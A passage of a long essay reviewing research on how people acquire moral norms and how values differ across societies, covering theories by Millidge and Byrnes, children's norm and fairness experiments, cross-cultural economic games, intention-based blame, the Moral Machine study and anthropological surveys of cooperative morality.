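Millidge gives innate drives a smaller role. He argues that the brain learns about values mostly as it learns everything else, by predicting what it will see and hear, especially speech. Concepts that appear in similar contexts sit close together in the brain's internal map. People talk constantly about who behaved well or badly, so concepts of value become prominent on that map. Words such as "good" and "right" become strongly linked to reward, and the link spreads to neighbouring concepts. A child who keeps hearing "modest" alongside words of praise comes to feel that modesty is good. With practice, judging people by their modesty becomes a habit of thought, which may persist after the person stops believing in it.

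Millidge thinks this also explains why political opinions come in bundles. If you already favour one policy and keep hearing it mentioned alongside another, you will tend to favour the second too, even if neither follows from the other. Propaganda can work by the same kind of repetition. As with norms, such bundling would reduce the number of bits needed to describe a person's opinions.

In an undated comment posted under the name beren, Millidge says that the brain has no hard-wired drives for morality or empathy as it has for basic bodily needs. He says people learn these from their society or extend them from more basic rewards, and he thinks this is why they obey hunger much more reliably than their ideals. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward directly contradicts the claim that the brain has no such drives. The claim about hunger also has exceptions, since many millions of Muslims go without food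 and water during the day throughout Ramadan. Millidge could reply that they eat at sunset, and that a norm requiring them to starve would not last long.

A bigger difficulty is that prediction better explains how people know their society's values than why they care about them. An anthropologist can learn to predict what will shock a village without being shocked herself. Millidge needs the link to reward to explain why people care, so his account isn't purely one of prediction. His emphasis on language also fits some norms poorly. People learn how close to stand to a stranger, perhaps by watching others, although hardly anyone talks about it.

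### Prediction or reward

Byrnes discussed this disagreement with a commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. The commenter, whose view is close to Millidge's, argued that people learn much of their morality from culture as part of predicting the world. On this view, instincts shape culture, but so do deliberate reasoning and the advantages of cooperation, which can exist even among selfish people. The commenter gave the example of utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Hardly anyone had utilitarian intuitions before the eighteenth century, the commenter said, but some people now feel them viscerally because they have been exposed to the idea enough.

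Byrnes called his reply "a bit of a nitpick". He agreed that language models absorb culture by predicting it, but not that humans do. He thinks that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they absorb it especially from those they regard as having high status. He also thought that the commenter had exaggerated how unnatural utilitarian compassion is. It draws on an innate feeling of compassion, just as xenophobia draws on other innate feelings, and it may be underdetermined which of them prevails. He pointed out that no comparable movement campaigns about whether trees have an even or odd number of leaves. (Rules about hats, or about which hand to eat with, seem nearly as arbitrary, though people may care about them as signs of respect or belonging.)

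One way to test this would be to separate the effects of exposure and admiration. If people absorb values by prediction alone, what they hear most should have the most effect, whoever says it. If they adopt values to win approval, a few words from someone they admire could outweigh years of lectures from someone they don't. Byrnes's observation about teenagers suggests that admiration matters a lot, although it is an everyday impression and not a controlled comparison. Millidge allows that people ignore sources they distrust and give more weight to people they feel close to. But something has to determine whom they feel close to, and a social drive is the obvious candidate.

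Approval alone can't explain how people come to hold local norms either, because Bob has to predict what will please his friends before he can try to please them. In the experiment with plastic discs, nobody had praised the children for wanting the discs. The children may have imagined their peers being impressed, or they may have concluded that discs were worth having. The most plausible view is that prediction gives people most of their knowledge of local norms, while social drives affect which norms they attend to and come to care about. If so, the disagreement is mostly about how people absorb culture, and it has little bearing on how much culture there is to absorb.

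### How much each account leaves to culture

These accounts can be compared using the terms introduced earlier, although none of the writers counts bits. If genes contained fixed rules, the specification of the innate part, K(D), would be longer, and the extra information needed for culture, K(C|D), would be correspondingly shorter. If genes provided a menu, culture would also add little information. If they provided only biases, culture would add much more, because a learner who finds some rules easier than others still has to learn the rules themselves.

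Henrich's theory requires a larger K(D) than Heyes's because it includes a specialised innate capacity for norms. Heyes attributes part of that capacity to culture. This needn't reduce the total length, but it changes what an engineer would have to copy. Besides a complete list of a society's norms, the engineer would need the conversations and corrections through which children learn to think about norms. For Byrnes, the innate part includes the circuits for approval and sympathy, while the norms come from other people. His theory also leaves more to individual history, or K(V|D,C), since a description of someone's values would have to reflect whom she happened to admire and what she enjoyed.

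Millidge gives culture the largest role. He thinks much of the information in a person's values is in the meanings of words. Those meanings made up most of the twelve million bits in the estimate for language, but only some of the meanings concern values.

Even if a mechanism such as Byrnes's drive could absorb any moral code, people who have it might live in a society with only a handful of norms. But unless genes contain the rules or a detailed menu of them, someone with only the innate part would be ready to care about norms but wouldn't have any. If Heyes is right, even that readiness would be incomplete.

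## Experiments on when children take on their society's norms

If people inherit a readiness for norms but learn the norms themselves from others, young children should behave similarly everywhere, then differ more between societies as they learn the local rules. Psychologists have tested this mainly with toys, puppets and sweets. Sharing a sweet matters much less than choosing whom to marry, but experimenters can offer the same choice to children in Berlin and in the Amazon.

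### Protest over a made-up game

Children copy adults from infancy. They even copy steps that do nothing useful, such as tapping a box with a stick before opening it. Psychologists call this overimitation and have observed it outside Western societies too, though it is not equally common everywhere. Overimitation would help a child learn customs that have no obvious purpose. But a child who taps the box may believe only that people usually do so, or that tapping helps open it, without believing that everyone ought to tap it.

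To test whether children understand that people ought to follow rules, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, watched how children reacted when someone else broke one. The first experiment tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres. In a game called "daxing", an adult pushed a block across a board with a bat until it fell into a gutter. The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet named Max said he was going to dax, then tilted the board. In the control version, the adult had presented pushing and tilting as equally good, so Max broke no rule when he tilted the board.

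The three-year-olds often corrected Max when he made a mistake and rarely otherwise. They used the language of rules, such as "It does not go like this!" The two-year-olds also objected more to the mistake, but mostly by telling Max what to do, which is harder to distinguish from simply wanting him to do something else. In a second experiment, three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks and then saw Max use the blocks to build. They protested much more if he had said he was joining the game than if he had said he would rather build. They seem to have understood that the rule applied only to players.

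These children had learned the rule minutes earlier, and breaking it hurt nobody. Grueneisen (2019) cites other experiments in which preschoolers inferred arbitrary rules just by watching adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise concludes that children can learn much of what they need to know about norms without deliberate teaching.

Some researchers doubt that the puppet experiments are about social norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game differ from social norms. Someone who tilts the board isn't really daxing, whereas a guest who eats with the wrong hand is still eating. It also argues that children at play treat norms as negotiable rather than as fixed obligations. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) also question how much protest reveals about early understanding. Some children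 who stayed silent may have noticed Max's mistakes but been too shy to speak, since those who seldom helped him during the warm-up, when he forgot a tool he needed, also tended to protest less later. Because the children were all German, the experiments can't show that the ability is universal.

### Refusing to get less and refusing to get more

Comparisons across societies have relied more on sharing. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. In each pair, a decider aged 4 to 15 sat opposite a child of the same sex and a similar age, and an experimenter laid out food treats for both. The decider could accept the split or refuse it, in which case neither child got anything. Some splits were equal, with one treat each. The unequal splits gave the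 decider one treat and the partner four in half of the experiment, and the reverse in the other half. Some children might refuse offers for fun, so the researchers looked at whether they refused unequal splits more often than equal ones.

In all seven countries studied, children gave up a treat to stop a partner from getting more than they did. They began at ages 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, but only by age 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also refused to get *more* than their partner, and they began several years later.

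A child who refuses one treat also deprives the partner of four, which looks at least as much like rivalry as like fairness. The refusals therefore may not show that children are born with a sense of fairness towards themselves and learn fairness towards others. Blake and colleagues take the rivalry interpretation seriously, and suggest that the Mexican children may have started refusing late because they lived in a close-knit village, where most pairs already knew each other and may have felt less competitive. If so, the children in the seven countries share a dislike of being outdone, and perhaps no norm. According to Amir, Melnikoff and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Signatures of Inequity Aversion in Children Across Seven Societies*, some other animals seem to have a similar dislike, while few if any refuse to get more than a companion.

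Amir and colleagues also tested whether the differences between countries reflected what children wanted. A child might accept four treats out of a habit of taking whatever an adult offers, and a child who thinks for longer has more chance to overcome that habit. The researchers reanalysed the choices of 807 of the children and how long each choice took. In their model, a child gradually gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for accepting or refusing. Stronger preferences, greater caution and slower hand movements each change the spread of decision times in a different way, so the model can separate them. Differences in the direction and strength of children's preferences best explained the variation between societies.

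Nobody has yet explained why children in those three countries refuse to get more than another child. Blake and colleagues suggested that Western societies put more pressure on children to treat others equally, and noted that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. Later results don't fit this explanation well. Guerra, Mesurado and Solovey (2025), in *Development of inequity aversion in argentine children in different SES populations*, ran the same game with 297 children aged 5 to 12 in the province of Buenos Aires. Neither the poorer nor the middle-class children refused to get more, although Guerra and colleagues describe Argentina as the most Europeanised country in Latin America. They also cite research in which Chinese children refused to get more from the age of seven. Blake wrote that the aversion to getting more seems to be learned but that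 its cause is unknown. The experiment included no one older than 15, so children in the other four countries may still acquire the aversion later in their teens or as adults.

Even the aversion to getting less than others varies within a country. In Argentina, it appeared earlier and more strongly among the middle-class children. It may also be teachable. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* reports that people can acquire an aversion to getting either less or more than others by learning what others prefer. The strength and timing of a tendency can depend on other people even when it appears everywhere.

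### When children begin to share like local adults

In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, House, Silk and colleagues (2013) studied 326 children and 120 adults in six societies. The British Psychological Society's summary reports that American children became much more generous as they grew up, as did Aka children in central Africa, slightly later. Fijian children became more selfish until early adolescence. These differences appeared only when children had to give up something to be generous.

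House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) tested whether norms could explain the divergence in a larger experiment, *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. It included 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, from city-dwellers in Berlin and Phoenix to Hadza foragers in Tanzania. Each participant chose between two trays. One gave the participant two rewards and an absent, anonymous person none, while the other gave them one each. Before choosing, participants watched a video of a local adult talking about the choice. In the neutral version, the adult said that both trays were OK.

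After the neutral video, children's choices began to resemble those of adults in their own society at about age 8, and the resemblance became statistically reliable at about 10. Among younger children the relationship was, if anything, reversed. Young children in Berlin and in La Plata, Argentina, were the least likely to share, although adults in those two cities were the most likely. In Pune, India, and on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, older children were still less generous than adults. Adults in both places were almost evenly divided over whether sharing or keeping was more correct, so the children may have had no clear standard to learn.

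In six of the societies, other children saw a video in which the adult called sharing right and keeping wrong, or the reverse. Across all ages, the video favoring sharing multiplied the odds that a child would share by about four, compared with the neutral video, while the one favoring keeping cut the odds by more than half. The effect of the video favoring sharing became reliable at about age 6 or 7 in the combined data, though it was present at 4 in Berlin and Phoenix. House and colleagues suspect that the youngest children in those two cities were doing what an adult seemed to want. Letting the effect develop differently in each society did not improve the statistical model, which suggests that it develops in broadly similar ways across them.

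House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere become more willing to make sacrifices to follow norms as they grow older, and that this makes their behavior diverge across societies. The evidence that this willingness grows is weaker than the evidence that children respond to norms. Praise for sharing affected older children only modestly more than younger ones, and the effect of praise for keeping did not clearly change with age. In some places few children shared even after the neutral video, so praise for keeping could not reduce sharing much.

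Willingness to punish also seems to develop in similar ways across societies. *Third-party punishment* means giving something up to punish someone for mistreating another person. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) reports that 603 children in six societies began to do this in middle childhood, and that the behaviour developed similarly across those societies. *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment* (2025) describes an experiment in which 535 children aged 5 to 15, in countries including Canada, Peru, Uganda and Vanuatu, could give something up to prevent unfair sharing between two absent children. Adults' punishment of unfairness varies strikingly between societies, so children may mostly share a starting point.

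### Two peoples in the Congo Basin

A recent experiment in the Republic of the Congo shows that such games may capture little of a society's norms. Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026), in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, studied two peoples who live in the same villages. The BaYaka, who forage, must share food with anyone who asks, and taboos determine which part of a kill goes to whom. Among the Bandongo, who fish and farm, families own what they produce and keep track of debts. In the experiment, 179 children and adults chose between keeping two sweets and giving one away, once with a recipient from their own people and once with one from the other.

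Lew-Levy and colleagues had expected children to learn the norms for sharing with their own people first, but found no sign of this. Their average estimates for when children's choices became adult-like ranged from 11.5 to 13.3 years, with each interval running from about 5 or 6 to at least 18. The estimates were uncertain partly because there was hardly any change to measure. In the model, the estimated rate of sharing was 42% before children learn any norms and 36% to 45% among adults, depending on who was giving to whom. Adults of the two peoples also shared at similar rates, despite their different rules. The researchers doubt that choices about an anonymous recipient reflect real sharing, which depends on kinship, past favours and need. A choice between two trays can reveal at most one bit about a person's norms, so researchers can use experiments like these to detect a difference between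 societies but can find out almost nothing about how much each child has learned.

The interviews were more informative. In them, 22 of 35 Bandongo adults said they had learned through instruction to share with their own people, compared with 4 of 31 BaYaka. Most BaYaka said they had learned by watching and imitating. Their memories were incomplete, since none of them mentioned being sent round with plates of food, although the researchers had seen adults give children this job every evening. Still, Heyes's proposed test of whether people inherit a capacity for norms requires this kind of variation in teaching.

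### Norms or other surroundings

None of these experiments assigned children to a society. Children in Pune and Berlin differ in wealth, schooling, family size and ancestry as well as norms, and any of these could affect how they share. An effect of schooling would still be partly cultural, because schools help pass on a society's culture. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) cites an experiment in which children randomly given a preschool place preferred more equal outcomes years later.

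Experiences that involve no teaching can also influence children. House and colleagues cite research finding that children exposed to civil war between the ages of 7 and 12 became markedly more egalitarian in costly sharing, while those exposed between 3 and 6 did not. Children in different societies begin to diverge at roughly the same age, 7 to 12. Middle childhood may therefore be a time when children are especially sensitive to their surroundings in general, including dangers and shortages.

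To isolate the effect of norms, Schroeder and colleagues randomly assigned 99 Boston-area children aged 9 to 11 to one of two slideshows about an invented place called "Neighborhood X". The same actors appeared in both, but in one they binned their litter and returned dropped money, and in the other they littered and kept the money. The children then guessed how many residents would do various things, including some the slides had not shown, such as recycling. Those who had seen the bad version expected residents to behave worse in all of these ways. When dividing 13 quarters with an unknown child from Neighborhood X, they typically gave five, while children who had seen the good version typically gave six.

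Here only the slideshow can explain the difference, although the children may have been following the local norm or may have thought that people who litter deserve less. The effect was also limited to Neighborhood X. When the children later had a chance to help the experimenters by turning words into code, their beliefs about their own neighbourhoods best predicted how helpful they were. They had learned within minutes how people behave in Neighborhood X and adjusted to it, without any sign that their own values had changed. Lasting change probably takes longer and more personal contact. Schroeder and colleagues cite a mentoring programme in middle childhood whose participants were still more helpful and generous than a comparison group two years later.

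## Economic games and moral judgments compared across societies

In economic games, adults divide a sum of money however they like, and the sum may be worth a day's wages or more. Researchers have also asked adults in many societies to judge the same fictional wrongs. Both methods help researchers learn whether people in different societies have different basic concerns, or share the same concerns but extend them to different people and weigh them differently.

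### Three games with money

In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum, say $100, and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts an offer of $30, she gets $30 and the first player keeps $70. If she refuses, neither gets anything. The players are anonymous and play only once, so someone who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, and a first player who expected this would offer no more. Hardly anyone plays that way. University students most often offer half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time, according to *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005).

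In the dictator game, the first player decides how much of the $100 to hand over, and the second player can't refuse. The game therefore helps to separate generosity from fear of refusal. The most common choice among students is to give nothing, though their average is usually between $20 and $30.

In the public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Suppose four players have $20 each and can put any amount into a common pot. The experimenter adds 60 cents for every dollar in the pot and divides the total equally, so each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every player, including the one who gave it. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $32. But if one keeps his $20 while the others contribute everything, he ends up with $44 and they get $24 each.

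### Offers in fifteen small-scale societies

Until the mid-1990s nearly all the players were students, and students in Pittsburgh and Tokyo behaved much alike. Then Joseph Henrich took the ultimatum game to the Machiguenga, who farm small clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average and refused only one offer. Henrich (2000) argued that if other researchers could replicate this elsewhere, economists would have to reconsider whether all humans make economic decisions in the same way. Twelve fieldworkers went on to run the game in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. These are the results from eight of them:

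| Society | Livelihood | Pairs | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whaling and trade | 19 | 57% | Not comparable |
| Aché, Paraguay | Gardens and foraging | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 56 | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardens | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Forest gardens | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
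| Machiguenga, Peru | Forest gardens | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | Forest gardens | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 |

(In Lamalera the fieldworker showed second players made-up offers, so their refusals can't be compared with the rest.)

First players did not commonly offer as little as possible in any society, and *Evolution and the ultimatum game* notes that experiments across societies have consistently failed to find people playing purely to maximise money. Fear of refusal can't fully explain this. The Tsimane accepted every offer, although nearly half were for 30% or less. In the dictator game, where recipients can't refuse, the Tsimane still gave away 32% on average and the Hadza 20%. Few people in either society gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students.

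The samples were small and the procedures varied. Players in Lamalera divided cigarettes worth ten days' wages, while most others divided about a day's wage. The fieldworker among the Aché explained the game by comparing it to sharing the fat of a hunted animal, which may well have encouraged even splits. However, earlier experiments had found that raising the stakes as much as 25 times changed offers by only 1% or 2% of the total. Henrich also used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, whose average offer was 26%, Mapuche farmers in Chile (34%) and students in Los Angeles (48%). Differences in method probably explain some of the gaps between societies, but not the gaps among these three groups.

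Average offers make societies look more different than their members are. A player's society accounted for only about 12% of the variance in individual offers. Some of the remaining 88% is noise, because people don't play the same way every time. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* cites correlations of about 0.6 between people's choices in such games six weeks apart, and 0.36 after about four months. If only 60% of the variation within societies were stable, society would account for about 19% of the stable variation. If only 36% were stable, it would account for about 27%. This correction is rough, but most of the stable variation would still be within societies.

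### Markets, strangers and neighbours

Two rankings of the societies explained 47% of the variance between their average offers. One ranked them by how much people's livelihood depended on cooperating with others outside the family. The other combined market involvement, settlement size and political complexity. Offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either. The fieldworkers produced most of the rankings by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move, which is a subjective method. Henrich and colleagues also couldn't tell whether trade makes people fairer or fairness makes trade easier.

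Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran a second round of experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. They used a better measure of market involvement, the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or catching. Average offers in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47%, and the share of food bought accounted for about half of the variation between populations. The Au were an exception in both rounds, since they bought 1% of their food but made fairly high offers.

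Christians and Muslims also made higher offers than followers of local religions in the dictator and ultimatum games, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent. About nine in ten participants belonged to a world religion, and the others were concentrated in a few places, so the effect of religion remains uncertain.

Community size was more closely related to punishment. In one of the games, a third player with $50 could pay $10 to take $30 from someone who had divided $100 unfairly. The most common choice in communities of about 50 people was never to punish, but in the researchers' model, the most common choice in communities of 5,000 was to punish any offer below half. Their explanation is that gossip and reputation discourage bad behavior where everyone knows everyone, but larger communities need people who will punish strangers.

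Like the sharing experiments in the Congo Basin, these games mostly test how people treat anonymous strangers. The link with markets is therefore evidence about how widely people apply fairness, but it provides little evidence about whether they care about it.

It is also unclear how much of the variation people learn from one another. A woman who buys rice from strangers every week may find out for herself that most of them are honest. Evolutionary psychologists use the term "evoked culture" for differences that circumstances produce from a shared psychology, without people copying one another. The Hadza results fit this idea well. People in the largest camp offered 40% on average and those in the smaller camps 27%, but Hadza often move between camps, so they are unlikely to have grown up with the norms of the camp they were in.

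The Achuar and Quichua of one community in Ecuador live side by side and often intermarry, yet the Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. The fieldworker paired players from the two groups at random, so both faced the same chance of refusal. Climate and crops can't easily explain the difference, though only about 15 people from each group played each role. A person's wage labour or schooling also rarely predicted their offers within a society. You would expect this if people follow their community's norm, although some of these measures may have been too crude to detect an effect of individual experience.

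### Playing by local customs

The Orma immediately called the public goods game the "harambee game", after the collections their villages hold to build a school or a road, and contributed 58% of their stake on average. Wealthier families are expected to give more to a harambee, and wealthier Orma gave more in the game. Wealth did not affect their offers in the ultimatum game, which hadn't reminded them of a harambee. They seem to have been following a rule for a particular kind of occasion, since a general level of generosity would not explain why wealth mattered in only one of the games.

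The Au and their neighbours the Gnau sometimes offered more than half of the money, and the other players often refused these offers. In much of Melanesia, a person who accepts a large gift has to repay it, perhaps at an awkward time or with political support, and ranks below the giver until then. Refusing an offer of 60% makes sense if the player sees it as that kind of gift.

Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, argues that customs like these prevent the games from measuring values at all. Some researchers have compared the ultimatum game to a portable thermometer, but a thermometer has to measure the same thing in every society. The Machiguenga regarded the second player's role as bad luck and did not see a low offer as an insult. Jiménez-Buedo suggests that they were playing a different game from the students in Los Angeles, despite having the same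 instructions. Their offers therefore don't show that they are less sensitive to norms than Californians are.

She adds that the games have this problem even within one society. Dictators give less if they can hide their choice, and many take money from the other player if the rules allow it. Krupka and Weber found in experiments that dictators' choices in both versions tend to match what people consider appropriate in that version. It is hard to call someone generous or selfish based on a game when a small change in the rules reverses the result.

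This objection is a good reason not to rank societies by how fair they are. But the differences are still meaningful, because people must have learned about harambees and Melanesian gifts from others. If anything, the objection suggests that average offers leave out most of the relevant culture. To predict how the Au will respond to an offer of 60%, you need to know what accepting a gift commits them to.

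### Punishing people who contribute

Students in different cities behaved very differently once they could punish one another repeatedly. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the public goods game described above, with 20 tokens each instead of $20. Students played ten rounds in the same group of four. In one version, they could punish another player after each round by paying one token to take three from that player.

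Punishing free riders, who contribute little while benefiting from others' contributions, looks like a widely shared response. In *Who punishes?*, Andrews describes it as probably an evolved mechanism that helps maintain cooperation. The amount students spent on it varied only modestly between cities. But some students also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. This behavior, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, varied far more. Students in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham did it least, and those in Muscat and Athens did it most.

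The effect on cooperation was large. Without punishment, students in Melbourne contributed an average of 4.9 tokens and those in Athens 6.4. With punishment, the average rose to 14.1 in Melbourne but fell to 5.7 in Athens. The two groups' contributions without punishment would not have predicted this difference. Across all 16 cities, people contributed less where there was more antisocial punishment.

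Revenge is the most likely motive for punishing contributors. Punishers were anonymous, but a free rider who lost tokens could guess that the generous players had taken them. In most of the cities, people who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish contributors in the next. Others may have resented being shown up, or wanted to push someone who had contributed as much as they had to give more. That last motive isn't really antisocial, so the label doesn't quite fit some of the punishers.

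Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where courts and police were less reliable and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. The students were of similar age and social class, so wealth is less likely to explain the differences than it would be in a comparison of foragers and city-dwellers. But students in one city can't represent a whole country, and a comparison of 16 cities can't show whether weak courts encourage revenge. Keeping the same four people together could also turn one early act of spite into a feud, which would exaggerate small differences in values. Feuds can't be the whole explanation, though, because students in the cities where contributors were later punished most had already contributed less in the first round, before any punishment.

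### Accidents, intentions and blame

Researchers can ask people to judge wrongs that would be unethical to stage. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in Los Angeles, a Ukrainian village and eight small-scale societies. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag. Some people heard that he took it on purpose, and others that he mistook it for his own. Other stories were about hitting someone, poisoning a village well and breaking a food taboo. Participants judged how bad the act was, whether the man should be punished and how it would affect his reputation.

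Overall, intention multiplied the odds of a judgment one point harsher by about five. The figure was 20 for theft and seven for poisoning, but only about 1.5 for the food taboo. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village. It had no statistically significant effect overall among Himba herders in Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The societies disagreed most about how much intention matters to theft and largely agreed that it matters little to breaking a taboo, although one might have expected them to disagree most about taboos and least about serious harm.

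With about 32 people per society, the study could easily have missed a real but modest effect. People on Yasawa also didn't ignore reasons entirely. Like people almost everywhere in the study, they excused a man who hit someone in self-defence, or to get at a bucket and put out a fire. They didn't excuse a man who hit someone because he mistook a playful scuffle for a real fight, though people in Los Angeles found this much more forgivable. Some Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's minds, and Barrett and colleagues note that Yasawa is in that region. Someone who follows such a norm may understand that an act was an accident and still think it improper to take this into account.

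Fieldwork in Madagascar supports the distinction between understanding intentions and using them to assign blame. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe how Malagasy people expect disaster to follow incest even if the couple didn't know they were related. The disaster may strike innocent people, and the whole community has to help put things right. Astuti and Bloch found that Malagasy people understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest, and treat the couple's blame and the threat to the community as separate matters. It would be easy to confuse the two in a study that asks people to respond to a story on a five-point scale.

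Westerners also disregard intentions in some cases. For example, a driver who didn't notice the speed limit still gets a fine. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* argues that people everywhere judge some acts only by their outcomes, though societies differ in which acts they judge this way.

### Whom a self-driving car should spare

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, the largest comparison of moral judgments, Awad and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed and it had to kill one group or another. They collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

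These preferences varied mostly in strength between countries, and the overall preference rarely reversed. People in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for the young. People in a group of mostly Latin American countries, plus France and some places under French influence, had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

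The visitors chose to take part and were mostly young, educated men, so they can't represent their countries. Someone in Jakarta who seeks out a website about self-driving cars may have more in common with a similar person in Toronto than with her own grandmother, so the study could have missed larger differences between cultures. It also offered a fixed list of considerations, so nobody could answer that the car should spare its owner's relatives or that a machine shouldn't make the choice. The preference for saving more people does also appear outside online samples. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that horticulturalists in Nicaragua were highly willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several in similar dilemmas.

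### Shared concerns with different reach

The evidence suggests that societies differ more in how broadly they apply moral concerns and how much weight they give them than in which concerns they have. The best candidates for a difference in basic concerns are the Au who refuse generous offers and the students who punish generous players. But both reactions are understandable, since many people elsewhere have felt uneasy about a gift they couldn't repay or wanted to get back at someone who embarrassed them.

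*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* compared five small-scale and two large-scale societies and found that people generally condemned a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities considered it acceptable. Caring less about distant wrongs may therefore be a common human tendency. Deference to authorities is also common, but like the prestige bias, it lets culture determine what the norms are.

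This conclusion risks being true by definition. Almost any two customs express the same concern if you describe the concern vaguely enough, and "fairness" can cover both an even split and a larger share for the person who did the work. Differences in scope and weight can also matter as much as differences in basic concerns, because they determine whether a stranger gets half the money or a quarter of it, and whether an honest mistake excuses someone who took the wrong bag.

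Specifying the weights might not take many bits. Suppose a society has ten concerns, each of which can have one of four weights in each of 20 kinds of relationship. That makes 200 choices of two bits each, or 400 bits, and fewer if markets or the size of the community make some choices predictable. The customs that put a concern into practice need a much longer description. When a crew in Lamalera brings home a whale, set parts go to the harpooner, the crew and others, including the man who made the sail. A visitor who knew only that the Lamalera care about fair division would probably guess that the crew get some of the meat, but she would need to be told that the sailmaker does too.

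## Surveys and ethnographies of moral values worldwide

Some researchers think that every society has the same handful of basic moral ideas. Others point out that people in different countries disagree sharply about divorce, obedience and sex. There is good evidence for both views, and which one looks right depends largely on how specifically you describe a norm. A visitor to Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village, would probably guess that people there disapprove of a man who keeps the whole whale, but she would have to be told that the sailmaker gets a share.

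### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematics of situations where the best choice depends on what others do, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. Respect for property, for example, lets two people who want the same field avoid a fight, because both accept that whoever had it first keeps it. The theory predicts that people everywhere will consider all seven good.

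The evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. Curry and colleagues used a sample of 60 societies from six regions, each with at least 1,200 pages of material and an anthropologist who had stayed more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and two of them judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They ended up with 962 judgments, and in 961 of them the behaviour counted as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of anyone.

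In 1690 the philosopher John Locke wrote that almost every moral principle is condemned in some society. The 60 societies are strong evidence against this claim, since none of them generally condemned any of the seven behaviours. But the average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have evidence for more of them, so many of the gaps probably reflect what anthropologists happened to write down.

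The method also made counterexamples hard to find. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Words such as "theft" and "cowardice" already express disapproval, so an anthropologist who saw people happily taking yams from a neighbour's garden might not call it theft. The theory is also consistent with people condemning cooperation that gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank.

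In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would refute the theory and objected that people moralise many things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues replied that rules about corpses protect other people from infection, and that much of sexual morality may turn out to be about cooperation too. That may be so, but nobody has shown it yet. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* raises a similar doubt about whether theorists' lists of moral concerns cover everything that matters to people in non-Western societies.

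### Reading 256 societies by machine

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to analyse the paragraphs because reading thousands of them by hand is slow. They compiled a list of words for each of the seven behaviours, such as "alliance", "give-and-take" and "birthright", and a program calculated the share of words in each paragraph that came from each list. They used the paragraphs already coded by hand to convert these shares into predictions of what a human coder would have found. This method let them cover all 256 societies in the archive that had paragraphs indexed under ethics.

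| Behaviour considered good | 60 societies, by hand | Same 60, by machine | All 256, by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 78% | 88% | 80% |
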